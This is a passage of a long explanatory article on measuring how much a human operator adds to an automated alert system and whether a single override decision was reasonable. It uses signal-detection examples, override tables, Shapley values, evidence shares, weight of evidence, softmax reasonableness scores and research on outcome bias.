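| Alert alone | 69.5% | 6.8% | 7.08 |
| Operator with alert | 73.9% | 5.3% | 7.59 |

The operator adds a value of 7.59 − 7.08, or 0.51. If examining a case takes time worth more than 0.51, the organisation would do better to act on the alert alone, even though this operator is rational and improves the decisions.

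### Counting the overrides

The operator can make decisions better or worse only in cases where the decision differs from the alert. In the running example, the two differ in 59 of every 1,000 cases.

| Override | Cases per 1,000 | Change in payoff for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses a false alert | 24 | +20 | +480 |
| Dismisses a true alert | 7 | −30 | −210 |
| Catches a signal the system missed | 16 | +30 | +480 |
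| Acts on noise the system left alone | 12 | −20 | −240 |
| **All overrides** | **59** | | **+510** |

Dividing the total of 510 by the 1,000 cases again gives 0.51. The overrides improve the decision in 4.0 percent of all cases and worsen it in 1.9 percent.

About a third of this operator's overrides are mistakes, even though the operator uses the evidence as well as possible. The error rate is highest after silence, where 12 of the 28 acceptances are false alarms. Those overrides are still worth making, because catching a signal gains 30 and a false alarm loses only 20. A manager who graded operators on how often their overrides were right would discourage these overrides. The event in the running example, where the operator dismissed a true alert, belongs to the row with seven cases, and even an operator who uses the evidence as well as possible will keep producing such cases at about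 that rate.

The table also helps in deciding which cases an operator should review. Reviewing the 193 alerts gains 270, or about 1.4 per case. Reviewing the 807 silent cases gains 240, or about 0.3 per case. An operator with limited time should therefore start with the alerts, though reviewing only alerts would lose nearly half of the added value.

The log of alerts and decisions is enough to calculate the average human share, but override accounting also requires someone to find out what the overridden cases really were. The truth about the other 941 cases doesn't affect the comparison, because the operator and the alert system would have done the same thing in each.

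### Dividing the credit

Together, the operator and the alert system improve on always rejecting by 3.59 per case. The operator's share of this improvement depends on which of the two is counted first. If the alert system is counted first, the operator adds 0.51, or 14 percent of the total. If the operator is counted first, the operator adds 5.95 − 4.00 = 1.95, or 54 percent, and the alert system adds the remaining 1.64.

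The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. With two parties there are two orders, so the operator gets (0.51 + 1.95)/2 = 1.23, or 34 percent of the total, and the alert system gets the other 66 percent. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use the same formula to divide the value of a prediction among the features behind it. They note that the shares add up to the total and that parties who contribute the same amount get the same share. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies the formula to the pieces of information available to a person and an AI, but only those that appear in the data.

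Which figure to use depends on the decision. An organisation that already has the alert system and is deciding whether to keep the operator should use 0.51, because that is what it would lose without the operator. The Shapley value of 1.23 would mislead it, because half of what the operator would have achieved without the alert is included in that figure, and the organisation no longer works without the alert. The Shapley value makes more sense for dividing a joint gain, such as a bonus, when neither party has a claim to have been there first. It is also harder to obtain, because it requires the operator's payoff without the alert, which a log of aided decisions doesn't contain unless someone withheld the alert at random in some cases.

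### Why the gains overlap

The alert alone improves on always rejecting by 3.08 and the operator alone by 1.95. These gains sum to 5.03, but the actual combined gain is 3.59. The difference of 1.44 is due to overlap, which occurs even though the two detectors err independently. Out of 200 signals, the operator alone would catch 108, but the alert system has already flagged 75 of those 108, and a fraud that both detect counts only once.

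The gains from the operator and the system don't always overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a very rare disease that doctors treat only above a certain level of confidence. If neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's output can reach that level alone, neither has any value without the other, and whichever is added second appears to have produced the whole improvement. The paper proves that the value of an AI's information to someone who already has their own can be any multiple of its value in isolation, from zero upwards. The same must hold with the roles reversed, so an operator's unaided performance is a poor guide to what they add.

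There is also a ceiling on what two independent detectors can achieve together, which Pollack and Madans's result puts at 2.5 for the running example. To reach it, someone has to see both detectors' numbers, weight each by its detector's d′ and add them. The centres of the combined noise and signal curves are then d′_H² + d′_A² apart, and the standard deviation of each curve is the square root of that sum. Dividing the first by the second gives the combined sensitivity:

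$$d'_{max} = \sqrt{d_H'^2 + d_A'^2} = \sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.0^2} = 2.5$$

A yes/no alert can't reach this maximum because it doesn't show how far a score is from the cutoff. The example's system raises the same alert for a score of 1.5, just above its cutoff, and a score of 3.5. Someone who saw the scores would put the probability of a signal at about 40 percent in the first case and 97 percent in the second. The operator sees only an alert and has to use 72 percent for both.

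Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the size of this loss. They varied the alert's cutoff, adjusted the operator's two cutoffs to match, and recorded the highest sensitivity the pair could reach. Their results closely fit the formula √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3d′_Hd′_A), which gives about 2.3 for the running example. They also found that the pair gains most when the person and the alert are about equally sensitive. With an alert of d′ 2.0 and a person of d′ 1.0, the best combined sensitivity is about 2.06, so the person adds very little to the alert.

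The lost detail substantially reduces the value an operator can add. If the example's system displayed its score, a rational operator could earn 8.02 per case instead of 7.59, and the operator's added value would rise from 0.51 to 0.94, even though neither detector had improved. Added value therefore depends partly on the design of the display, and a low figure is not necessarily the operator's fault.

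This also assumes that the operator gives the alert the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar found only a narrow range of trust in which the operator and the alert together beat the better of the two alone. In the running example, the operator's best cutoff after an alert differs from the best cutoff after silence. An operator who moves only halfway from the unaided cutoff towards each of these adds 0.15 per case. One who moves two-fifths of the way does slightly worse than the alert alone, despite responding to every alert in the right direction.

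### When the two make the same mistakes

The ceiling of 2.5 applies only if the errors are independent, unlike those of the fraud analyst who rereads the fields that the system has already scored. If ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' errors among signals, and likewise among noise cases, the combined sensitivity becomes

$$d'_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{d_H'^2 + d_A'^2 - 2\rho\, d_H' d_A'}{1-\rho^2}}$$

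In the running example, this ceiling falls from 2.5 to about 2.1 when ρ is 0.5, and to exactly 2.0, the alert system's own sensitivity, when ρ is 0.75. At 0.75 the operator's observation is equivalent to the system's score with noise added, so it adds nothing for anyone who can see the score. Above 0.75 the ceiling rises again because the operator's reading helps show how large the shared error was, but few people could use it that way. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* derives a related condition for when a person and a machine together beat two people or two machines, which also depends on both the accuracies and the correlations.

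People also tend not to notice that their information overlaps with someone else's, which economists call correlation neglect. Suppose the operator in the running example keeps using the cutoffs of −0.15 and 2.15, which are right for independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the added value falls from 0.51 to about 0.04. If the correlation is 0.75, the operator's decisions are worse than the alert's by about 0.05 per case.

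Amin and colleagues build their model around this mistake and find three patterns as the AI improves, depending on how much of its information the person already has:

- With little overlap, the pair is best at first, and later the AI does better alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, because they count the shared evidence twice. A better AI makes the pair worthwhile, and a better one still should decide alone.
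- With a lot of overlap, there is no stage at which the pair is best, and the sensible arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

In all three, automation eventually becomes the better choice if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This assumes the person keeps double-counting. A rational person with any useful private information would always add something, though perhaps too little to justify paying for their time.

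### Does the operator know anything the system doesn't?

An operator can add little value, or make decisions worse, either because they have no useful information that the alert system lacks or because they have such information and use it badly. These problems have very different remedies, so it helps to test separately whether the operator has the information.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of whether an expert knows anything useful beyond the recorded data. If the expert does not, then among cases with identical data, the expert's decisions should be unrelated to what later happened. The test pairs cases that have the same data, swaps the expert's two decisions within each pair with a probability of one half, and counts the errors. It repeats this many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled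 versions, the expert must have been distinguishing between cases that look the same in the data.

They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors admitted 86 percent of the patients and were right 55 percent of the time, counting an admission as right if the patient later needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or met a similar criterion. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, summarises nine characteristics of each patient. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and would have caught 98 percent of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99 percent.

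The doctors nevertheless passed the test. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2. Fewer than one in a thousand shuffles did as well as the doctors. So the doctors used information that was unavailable to any algorithm using only those nine characteristics. For example, they may have asked patients whether they were taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

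However, the test detects information, not added value. The operator in the running example who never looks at the alert would pass it easily but has an added value of −1.13. A decision can also influence the outcome that the test treats as the truth, a possibility Alur and colleagues set aside. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the approach to college advisers, who choose which students to help and hope to change the outcome. The paper's statistical condition is necessary for expertise but not enough to prove it.

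A positive result is still useful for deciding where to use people. Alur, Raghavan and Shah look for groups of cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart and use human judgement selectively within them (*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, 2024). They found that people could improve predictions for some identifiable cases even where the algorithm was better on average.

Guo and colleagues measure how much the extra information is worth. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees only one party's decisions and makes the best use of them, and then work out how much better this decision-maker could do with some further piece of information:

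$$ACIV(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

D is the existing decisions, V is the new information, R is the best achievable expected payoff, and ACIV is the agent-complementary information value. If D is the alert and V is the operator's own evidence, ACIV in the running example is 0.51, which is the value a rational operator would add. A real operator can add at most this much, and any shortfall is what the operator loses by using the information badly. The operator who never looks at the alert has information worth 0.51 but loses 1.64 by ignoring the system.

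In practice, researchers can rarely observe the operator's evidence, so they use the operator's decisions instead, which can hide much of the evidence's value. Suppose the operator in the running example judges every case unaided and records only "signal" or "noise". Of 1,000 cases, 114 have an alert that this operator would call noise, and 64 of those (56 percent) are signals. That is well above the 40 percent needed to justify accepting, so the best decision is to follow the alert. Another 93 cases have no alert but look like signals to the operator. Only 33 of those (35 percent) are signals, so the best decision is again to follow the alert system. The operator's recorded answers are therefore worth nothing to anyone who has the alert, even though the evidence behind them is worth 0.51. The test of Alur and colleagues would still detect expertise, since an alert is true 94 percent of the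 time when the operator agrees and 56 percent when the operator doesn't. Obtaining the 0.51 requires knowing how strong the operator's evidence was.

### What happened when people joined the system

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of older experiments. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.23).

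That last comparison doesn't quite measure what people added, because people alone sometimes did better than the AI alone. Where the AI alone was better, the figure does measure what people added to it, and it was −0.54. Where people alone were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. One of the experiments found both patterns using the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with its help.

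Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) uses probability theory to reach a similar conclusion, that users who can't recognise when an aid is likely to be wrong would do better either to accept its advice routinely or to ignore it routinely. Practice may help people learn to recognise this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Few of the studies had done so, and other differences between the studies may explain the result.

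More recently, Guo and colleagues examined where the value is lost by reanalysing an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of all the available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15 percent. When people could see the AI's predictions, their final judgements contained about 30 percent, which was more than their unaided judgements but less than half of what the AI's predictions contained.

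*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the biggest recent comparison. In it, 416 paid raters judged 3,957 items and made 35,613 judgements, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was deceptive. Each item went to a committee of three raters, whose most common answer counted. Unaided, the committees were right on 62.5 percent of items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. The committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 percent.

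Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. For each combination, they used whichever rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's did best on the test items. Even with that advantage, the results averaged 0.3 points below those of the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

The running example shows why the 78 percent was never a realistic target. In 8.3 percent of cases, the unaided operator is right and the alert system is wrong. But someone who had only their two yes/no answers could do no better than follow the alert, and even an ideal operator aiming purely at accuracy would gain only 2.3 points. In most of the 8.3 percent, nobody could have known beforehand that the operator was right.

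Shi and colleagues also tested people working with a model's help, which is closer to an operator with an alert. One method showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, and another had Gemini, a Google model, divide the task into parts and fill in many of them. Accuracy was 61.7 percent with Sonnet's help, below Sonnet's own 65.3 percent, and 64.5 percent with Gemini's help, about a point above Gemini's own. Help also greatly changed which items people got right. The committees' accuracy rose on items that the model got right, but on items that it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with Sonnet's help and from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with Gemini's. In the terms of the override table, people with help made fewer overrides, losing many good ones along with the bad.

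The participants were crowd workers rather than specialists, and the models assisting them sometimes lacked the web search that the models working alone had, so the comparison with the model alone is imperfect. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models did fairly badly, which should have given people more room to help.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, so they were making decisions of their own. In another study it covers, of only 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. If judges differ that much, knowing the average value a human adds is of limited use to a court deciding whose overrides to allow.

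Added value also depends on what the payoffs include. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were investigated, but the gap was 9 percent when the staff decided. If the payoffs included only correct predictions, the staff's measured value would not reflect this smaller gap and would be reduced by any accuracy they gave up to achieve it.

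## In one past decision, how much did the person's own evidence count, and was the choice reasonable?

After an incident, investigators have to judge one decision instead of a year's worth. In the running example, the system raised an alert, the operator observed e = −1.5 and rejected the case, and the case turned out to be a signal.

The average human share can't be calculated for one event. In a log with a single row, the operator rejects 100 percent of cases, so the decision has an entropy of 0 whether or not one knows the alert, and the share is 0/0.

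The 42 percent calculated earlier for this operator is an average over all the operator's cases, so it is the same whether the evidence in a particular case was overwhelming or worthless. Douer and Meyer designed the evidence share and the reasonableness score for single events in which the operator chose the action. If a car brakes by itself, the driver contributed nothing, so neither measure applies.

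### Three estimates of one case

The evidence share compares three estimates of the probability that the case is a signal. Each is the estimate a person would make by reasoning correctly from a different set of information. All three start from the base rate of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4.

- *Alert only.* The example's system is about 10 times as likely to raise an alert for a signal as for noise. The alert therefore multiplies the odds by 10, which gives a probability of 72 percent.
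- *Own evidence only.* An observation of −1.5 is about 29 times as likely for noise as for a signal. It divides the odds by 29, which leaves a probability of about 1 percent.
- *Both.* Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 29 gives a probability of 8 percent.

If the combined estimate is close to the alert-only estimate, the operator's evidence changed little. If it is close to the estimate from the operator's evidence, the alert changed little. Writing A for the alert-only estimate, E for the estimate from the operator's own evidence, B for the estimate from both, and D for the distance between two estimates, the measure is

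$$\text{evidence share} = \frac{D(B,A)}{D(B,A)+D(B,E)}$$

It is 0 when the operator's evidence makes no difference to the estimate and 1 when the alert makes none.

For D, Douer and Meyer use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which geneticists use to compare genomes. To find the distance between two distributions P and Q, average them to get a third distribution, M. If P and Q are different, M is more uncertain than they are on average, and the distance is the square root of this extra uncertainty:

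$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{H(M)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(P)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)}$$

With entropies in bits, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common.

In the example, the combined estimate is 8 percent and the alert-only estimate is 72 percent, so their average is 40 percent. A 40 percent chance has an entropy of 0.971 bits, while the two estimates have entropies of 0.403 and 0.857 bits, or 0.630 on average. The difference is 0.340, and its square root, 0.58, is the distance between the two estimates. The same steps give a distance of 0.16 between the combined estimate and the 1 percent estimate from the operator's own evidence. The evidence share is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or 79 percent using the unrounded distances.

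The operator supplied most of the information in this case, even though the operator is the weaker detector and has an average share of only 42 percent. An observation as low as −1.5 is unusually strong evidence, while the average includes the many cases where the operator saw something ambiguous.

However, the 79 percent describes the evidence, not what the operator did with it. Douer and Meyer call the measure normative because it assumes that the operator combined the two sources correctly. An operator who observed −1.5, ignored it and decided by tossing a coin would get the same 79 percent. The alert changed the probability, but a rational operator would also have rejected this case if the system had given no alert, so the remaining 21 percent does not mean that the alert affected the decision.

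### How the share moves

With the same alert and the same two detectors, the share depends heavily on what the operator happened to observe.

| Operator's observation (e) | Own evidence only | Both | Evidence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1% | 8% | 79% |
| 0 | 8% | 45% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 72% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 89% | 30% |
| 3.0 | 88% | 99% | 64% |

An observation of 0.75 is halfway between the centres of the operator's noise and signal curves. It is equally likely under both, so the operator learns nothing from it and the share is zero. The share rises as the observation moves away from 0.75 in either direction.

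Douer and Meyer also varied the sensitivity (d′) of the operator and the alert system between 0.6 and 3, always assuming that the system had issued an alert. With e = −1.5, the operator's share is between 80 and 100 percent for most pairs of sensitivities. It falls when a poor operator has an excellent alert system, and is about 25 percent when the operator's d′ is 0.6 and the system's is 3. In general, a more sensitive alert system lowers the share and a more sensitive operator raises it.

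The exception is an observation of e = 1.5, for which a better operator can have a smaller share. With the example's alert system, the share is 22 percent for an operator with a d′ of 0.6, 30 percent at 1.5, and zero at 3.0. Noise centres on 0 for all of them, but signals centre on each operator's own d′. For the operator with a d′ of 1.5, an observation of 1.5 is typical of a signal. For the operator with a d′ of 3.0, it is halfway between the noise and signal curves, so it favours neither. An operator's general skill is therefore a poor guide to how much they contributed on a particular occasion.

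### Where the ratio misleads

If the alert and the operator's evidence point equally strongly in the same direction, the alert-only estimate and the own-evidence estimate are identical and the share is 50 percent, which seems right. Douer and Meyer give 50 percent whenever these two estimates coincide, but the share is undefined if neither source is informative, because all three estimates then equal the base rate and both distances are zero. This can't happen with the example's alert system, whose alerts are always informative, but it can with a system that is no better than chance.

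A ratio also does not show how large the distances are. When both sources strongly support the same conclusion, either alone would have led to nearly the same estimate, so the ratio compares two very small numbers. Douer and Meyer therefore recommend reporting the distances along with the share.

A harder test is a case where the operator's observation and the alert conflict and are equally strong. In the running example, this happens when the observation is about −0.8, which favours noise by a factor of 10, while the alert favours a signal by the same factor. The two cancel out, and the combined estimate returns to the base rate of 20 percent. The evidence share gives the operator 64 percent of the credit, rather than the half one would expect.

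The cause is the base rate (how common signals are), which affects all three estimates. In the next table, the detectors, the alert and the observation of −1.5 stay the same, and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Alert only | Own evidence only | Both | Evidence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 86% |
| 20% | 72% | 1% | 8% | 79% |
| 50% | 91% | 3% | 26% | 67% |
| 80% | 98% | 12% | 58% | 51% |

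When signals are rare, the combined estimate and the estimate from the operator's evidence are both close to zero, and so close to each other. This makes the alert look unimportant and gives the operator credit for agreeing with the base rate, which neither the operator nor the alert system determines.

The measure is defensible if taken literally. It shows how far off the final probability would have been without one of the sources, which does depend on the base rate. Without the operator's evidence, the estimate would have been 72 percent instead of 8. Without the alert, it would have been 1 percent instead of 8, a difference that hardly matters for most purposes. But dividing the credit according to how strong each source's evidence was requires a different measure.

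### Weighing the evidence

Statisticians measure how much a piece of evidence counts by its weight, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between signal and noise. Alan Turing used likelihood ratios of this kind for code-breaking in 1941 and named a unit for their logarithms, the ban, according to *Weight of Evidence*, a 1985 survey by the statistician I. J. Good. Good thought that a tenth of a ban was about the smallest weight people could perceive. In machine learning, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) proposes the measure for explaining a model's individual predictions, and *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) applies it to explanations that rank the features behind a prediction.

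For an alert and for an observation from the operator's two bell curves, the weights are

$$w(\text{alert})=\ln\frac{TPR}{FPR},\qquad w(e)=d'\left(e-\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

Positive weights favour a signal and negative ones favour noise. In the running example, the alert has a weight of +2.32 and the observation of −1.5 has a weight of −3.38. Their great convenience is that they add up. The logarithm of the odds given by the base rate, plus the weights of all the independent pieces of evidence, equals the logarithm of the final odds:

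$$-1.386+2.323-3.375=-2.438$$

This again corresponds to a probability of 8 percent. If we ignore the signs, the operator's evidence has a weight of 3.38 out of a total of 5.70, a share of 59 percent. This share does not depend on the base rate, and two equally strong sources always get 50 percent each.

The same event therefore gives quite different shares depending on how one measures the effect of each source.

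| How to measure the effect of each source | Share of the operator's own evidence |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon distance without the square root | 93% |
| Percentage points (64 against 7) | 90% |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (the evidence share) | 79% |
| Weight of evidence | 59% |

Good gives a reason to distrust percentage points as a measure of evidence. A rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 are equally large, but the second makes a likely hypothesis certain, which takes far stronger evidence. The running example has the same problem near zero. The alert always multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a probability of 20 percent to about 71 percent but a probability of 1 percent to only about 9 percent. The Jensen–Shannon distance partly corrects for this effect, and the weight of evidence removes it.

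Good also argues that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only suitable measure of weight. He assumes that the weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and that the final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. These assumptions imply that the weight is a function of the likelihood ratio. If weights must also add up, that function must be a logarithm, and the choice of unit cancels out when one calculates a share.

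The argument supports using the weight to measure evidence, but it doesn't show that a share of the total weight is a share of responsibility. Dropping the signs treats two opposing pieces of evidence as joint contributions to a result that only one of them favoured. The base rate should arguably be included too, since it favoured noise with a weight of 1.39. Including it gives the operator's evidence 48 percent of the total, the alert 33 percent and the base rate 20 percent. A large weight can also have little practical effect, since evidence that lowers a probability from one in a thousand to one in a million has a weight of almost 7 but would rarely change what people do.

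For an incident report, the signed weights and the three probabilities are more useful than any of the percentages. A reader can check the statement "The alert multiplied the odds of a signal by 10, and what the operator saw divided them by 29," and the writer doesn't have to choose between 59 and 79 percent to make it.

### When the evidence overlaps

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the alert system and the operator err independently. If the two share information and agree, the calculation counts some of that information twice. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a physician double-counts test results by adding them to an AI's recommendation that already reflects them.

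In the running example, the operator and the system disagree, and a correlation between their errors makes a signal more likely. Suppose the correlation is 0.5. If the operator's reading was unusually low for this case, the system's score was probably low too. The system still raised an alert, which is then stronger evidence of a signal than it would be if the errors were independent. The combined probability of a signal is 18 percent instead of 8 percent.

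At a correlation of 0.75 the probability reaches 49 percent, and the operator should have accepted the case. As the previous section explained, at this correlation the operator's observation is only a noisier version of the system's score. Every score high enough to trigger an alert justifies accepting, so nothing the operator observed could have justified dismissing the alert. The right choice changes from rejecting to accepting at a correlation a little over 0.7.

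An investigator who calculates 8 percent therefore relies on an assumption about where the operator's evidence came from. A fraud analyst who phoned the customer has evidence that the system lacked, unlike one who only reread the transaction.

### Was rejecting the case reasonable?

Whether the choice was reasonable depends on the payoffs as well as the 8 percent probability of a signal. Accepting had an expected payoff of 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10), or −8.4. Rejecting had an expected payoff of 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10, or 7.6, so it was the better choice by 16.

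One could stop there and call the best action reasonable and the other unreasonable. Douer and Meyer object that such a rule would condemn an operator for missing a minuscule advantage. They wanted a score that falls gradually as the chosen action gets worse, and they based it on the softmax function, a common model of how people choose. Softmax converts the expected payoffs, U, into probabilities of choosing each action:

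$$p(x)=\frac{e^{U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{U(x')}}$$

The e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, and not the operator's evidence. The reasonableness score is the probability of the action the operator chose divided by the probability of the best action. The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\text{reasonableness score}=e^{\,U(\text{chosen})-U(\text{best})}$$

The best action always scores 1. In the example, rejecting scores 1 and accepting scores e⁻¹⁶, about one in 9 million.

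By this measure, the operator's decision was entirely reasonable, although it led to a loss. Rejecting is wrong in 8 percent of cases with an alert and an observation of −1.5. Over 1,000 such cases, rejecting them all would miss about 80 signals but give a total payoff of +7,600. Accepting them all would catch those signals but raise about 920 false alarms, for a total of −8,400.

The verdict also holds if the figures are off by a fair amount. If the operator's d′ was 1.0 and not 1.5, an observation of −1.5 is weaker evidence, and the probability of a signal rises to 26 percent, still below the 40 percent that justifies accepting. Rejecting would have been the worse choice only if the operator's d′ was under about 0.72. At 0.6, for example, the probability is 46 percent and rejecting scores only 4 percent. An investigator can therefore judge the choice without knowing the operator's exact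 d′, as long as they know it was above about 0.72.

The score doesn't account for options missing from the list, which may matter more in practice. Many operators can investigate further before they decide. In the example, someone who knew for certain whether the case was a signal would earn 10, compared with 7.6 for rejecting it straight away, so a conclusive second check was worth up to 2.4. If such a check was available for less, the best action was to run it, and a score of 1 for rejecting straight away is too high. The warning at UBS seems to have been such a case, since the bank could presumably have looked into the trader's positions before deciding whether anything was wrong.

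### The score depends on the unit of payoff

The scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. With the example's payoffs, the worse action scores above 5 percent only when the probability of a signal is between 34 and 46 percent. Douer and Meyer attribute the extreme scores to the exponential function, but the numbers they chose for the payoffs also contribute.

Suppose the payoffs of 10 and −20 are in euros, and a colleague converts them to hundreds of euros. A correct decision now pays 0.1, a false alarm costs 0.1 and a miss costs 0.2. The event is the same and rejecting is still the better choice, but the difference between the two expected payoffs shrinks from 16 to 0.16, and the score for accepting rises from practically zero to 85 percent.

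| Payoffs divided by | Difference in expected payoff | Score for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | about 0% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 98% |

The score changes with the scale of the payoffs, which is a serious flaw in a number that might be used in a disciplinary hearing. If an investigator measured payoffs in hundreds of euros, an operator who accepted this case against strong evidence would look almost blameless. Adding the same amount to every payoff makes no difference, because the score depends only on the gap between the actions. The best action scores 1 on any scale, so the problem doesn't affect the operator in the example, who made the best choice. It affects operators whose choice was not quite the best, the people the graded score was supposed to be useful for.

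Models of choice normally have a parameter for this. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) multiplies the expected payoffs by a sensitivity, α, before applying softmax. At α = 0 the decision-maker chooses at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Helzner shows that the scale of the payoffs and α cannot be told apart unless one fixes the scale first, for example by setting the worst payoff to 0 and the best to 1. Douer and Meyer's formula has no α, which is the same as setting α to 1 in whatever unit the payoffs are in.

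Even with a fixed scale, the score depends on α. If the running example's payoffs run from 0 to 1 and α is still 1, accepting scores 59 percent. That score is meaningful only if there is a basis for the value of α, which a single decision can't provide. One option is to estimate α from many decisions by competent operators doing the same job. The score would then show how often such operators choose this action compared with the best one, given the same expected payoffs. That is close to what people mean when they ask whether a colleague might have done the same, but few organisations have the necessary data.

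A simpler solution is to skip softmax and report how much expected payoff the chosen action gave up, in a stated unit. Rejecting the case gives up 0 euros, and accepting it gives up 16 euros. The figure still depends on the unit, but the reader can see the unit and judge whether the amount is large.

Each source's contribution can also be measured by expected payoff instead of probability. Guo and colleagues value a single piece of information by how much it improves the best possible decision in the cases where it occurs. In the example, the best decision for someone who had only the alert was to accept. Learning that the operator had observed −1.5 would have changed the best decision to rejecting and raised the expected payoff by 16. For someone who had only the operator's observation, the best decision was to reject, and learning about the alert would not have changed it, so the operator's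 evidence was worth 16 and the alert 0. This is a third answer to how much the operator's evidence counted, after 79 and 59 percent, and the most relevant one for anyone who cares only about the decision.

### Whose payoffs?

Douer and Meyer define the payoffs as those the operator associates with each outcome, which may differ from the employer's. They point out that bank staff who handle fraud alerts worry about their reputation and about losing their supervisor's trust. Someone who expects trouble for every false alarm has a reason to dismiss alerts that the bank would want them to act on.

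Suppose a false alarm has a payoff of −10 for the bank but −40 for the operator, because the supervisor berates the operator for it. If the probability of a signal is 50 percent, rejecting is the best choice by the operator's payoffs and scores 1. By the bank's payoffs, accepting is better by 5, and rejecting scores under 0.01. Both scores are correct, because the operator responded sensibly to incentives that were bad for the bank. An inquiry that reported only the score based on the bank's payoffs would blame the operator for something the supervisor caused.

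Others neither work for the organisation nor set its payoffs, such as the patient whose tumour goes unnoticed. They may consider a miss far worse than the hospital does. In the running example, with the alert system unchanged, rejecting stops being the best choice if the penalty for a miss exceeds about 220, or 11 times the assumed 20. That figure is not absurd, since a bank's loss of 2 billion dollars exceeds the cost of an unnecessary inquiry by a much larger factor.

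The fairest payoffs for judging whether an operator did the job properly are those the organisation set and communicated before the event, because an operator can't weigh consequences that nobody mentioned. Investigators who choose payoffs afterwards will also find it hard to forget the harm the miss caused. If the organisation's payoffs neglected the patients, whoever set them is at fault.

### Why the outcome does not count

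The reasonableness score uses only what the operator knew at the time, so it is the same whether the rejected case was a signal or noise. Guo and colleagues likewise argue for comparing decisions with the best possible decisions given the available information, rather than the common practice of checking afterwards whether they were correct. Nobody can act on information they don't have. If 80 of the operator's 1,000 similar cases had been signals, no rule based on the alert and an observation of −1.5 could have picked them out.

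People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients, the same risk of failure as in the running example. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, though the students had all the information the physician had.

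The sample of twenty students was small, and each student saw both versions of each case, so some remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even among participants who said that the outcome should not count, the effect was 0.64 standard deviations. Like these participants, investigators always know how the case ended, which is a good reason to calculate the expected payoffs before discussing what the operator should have done.

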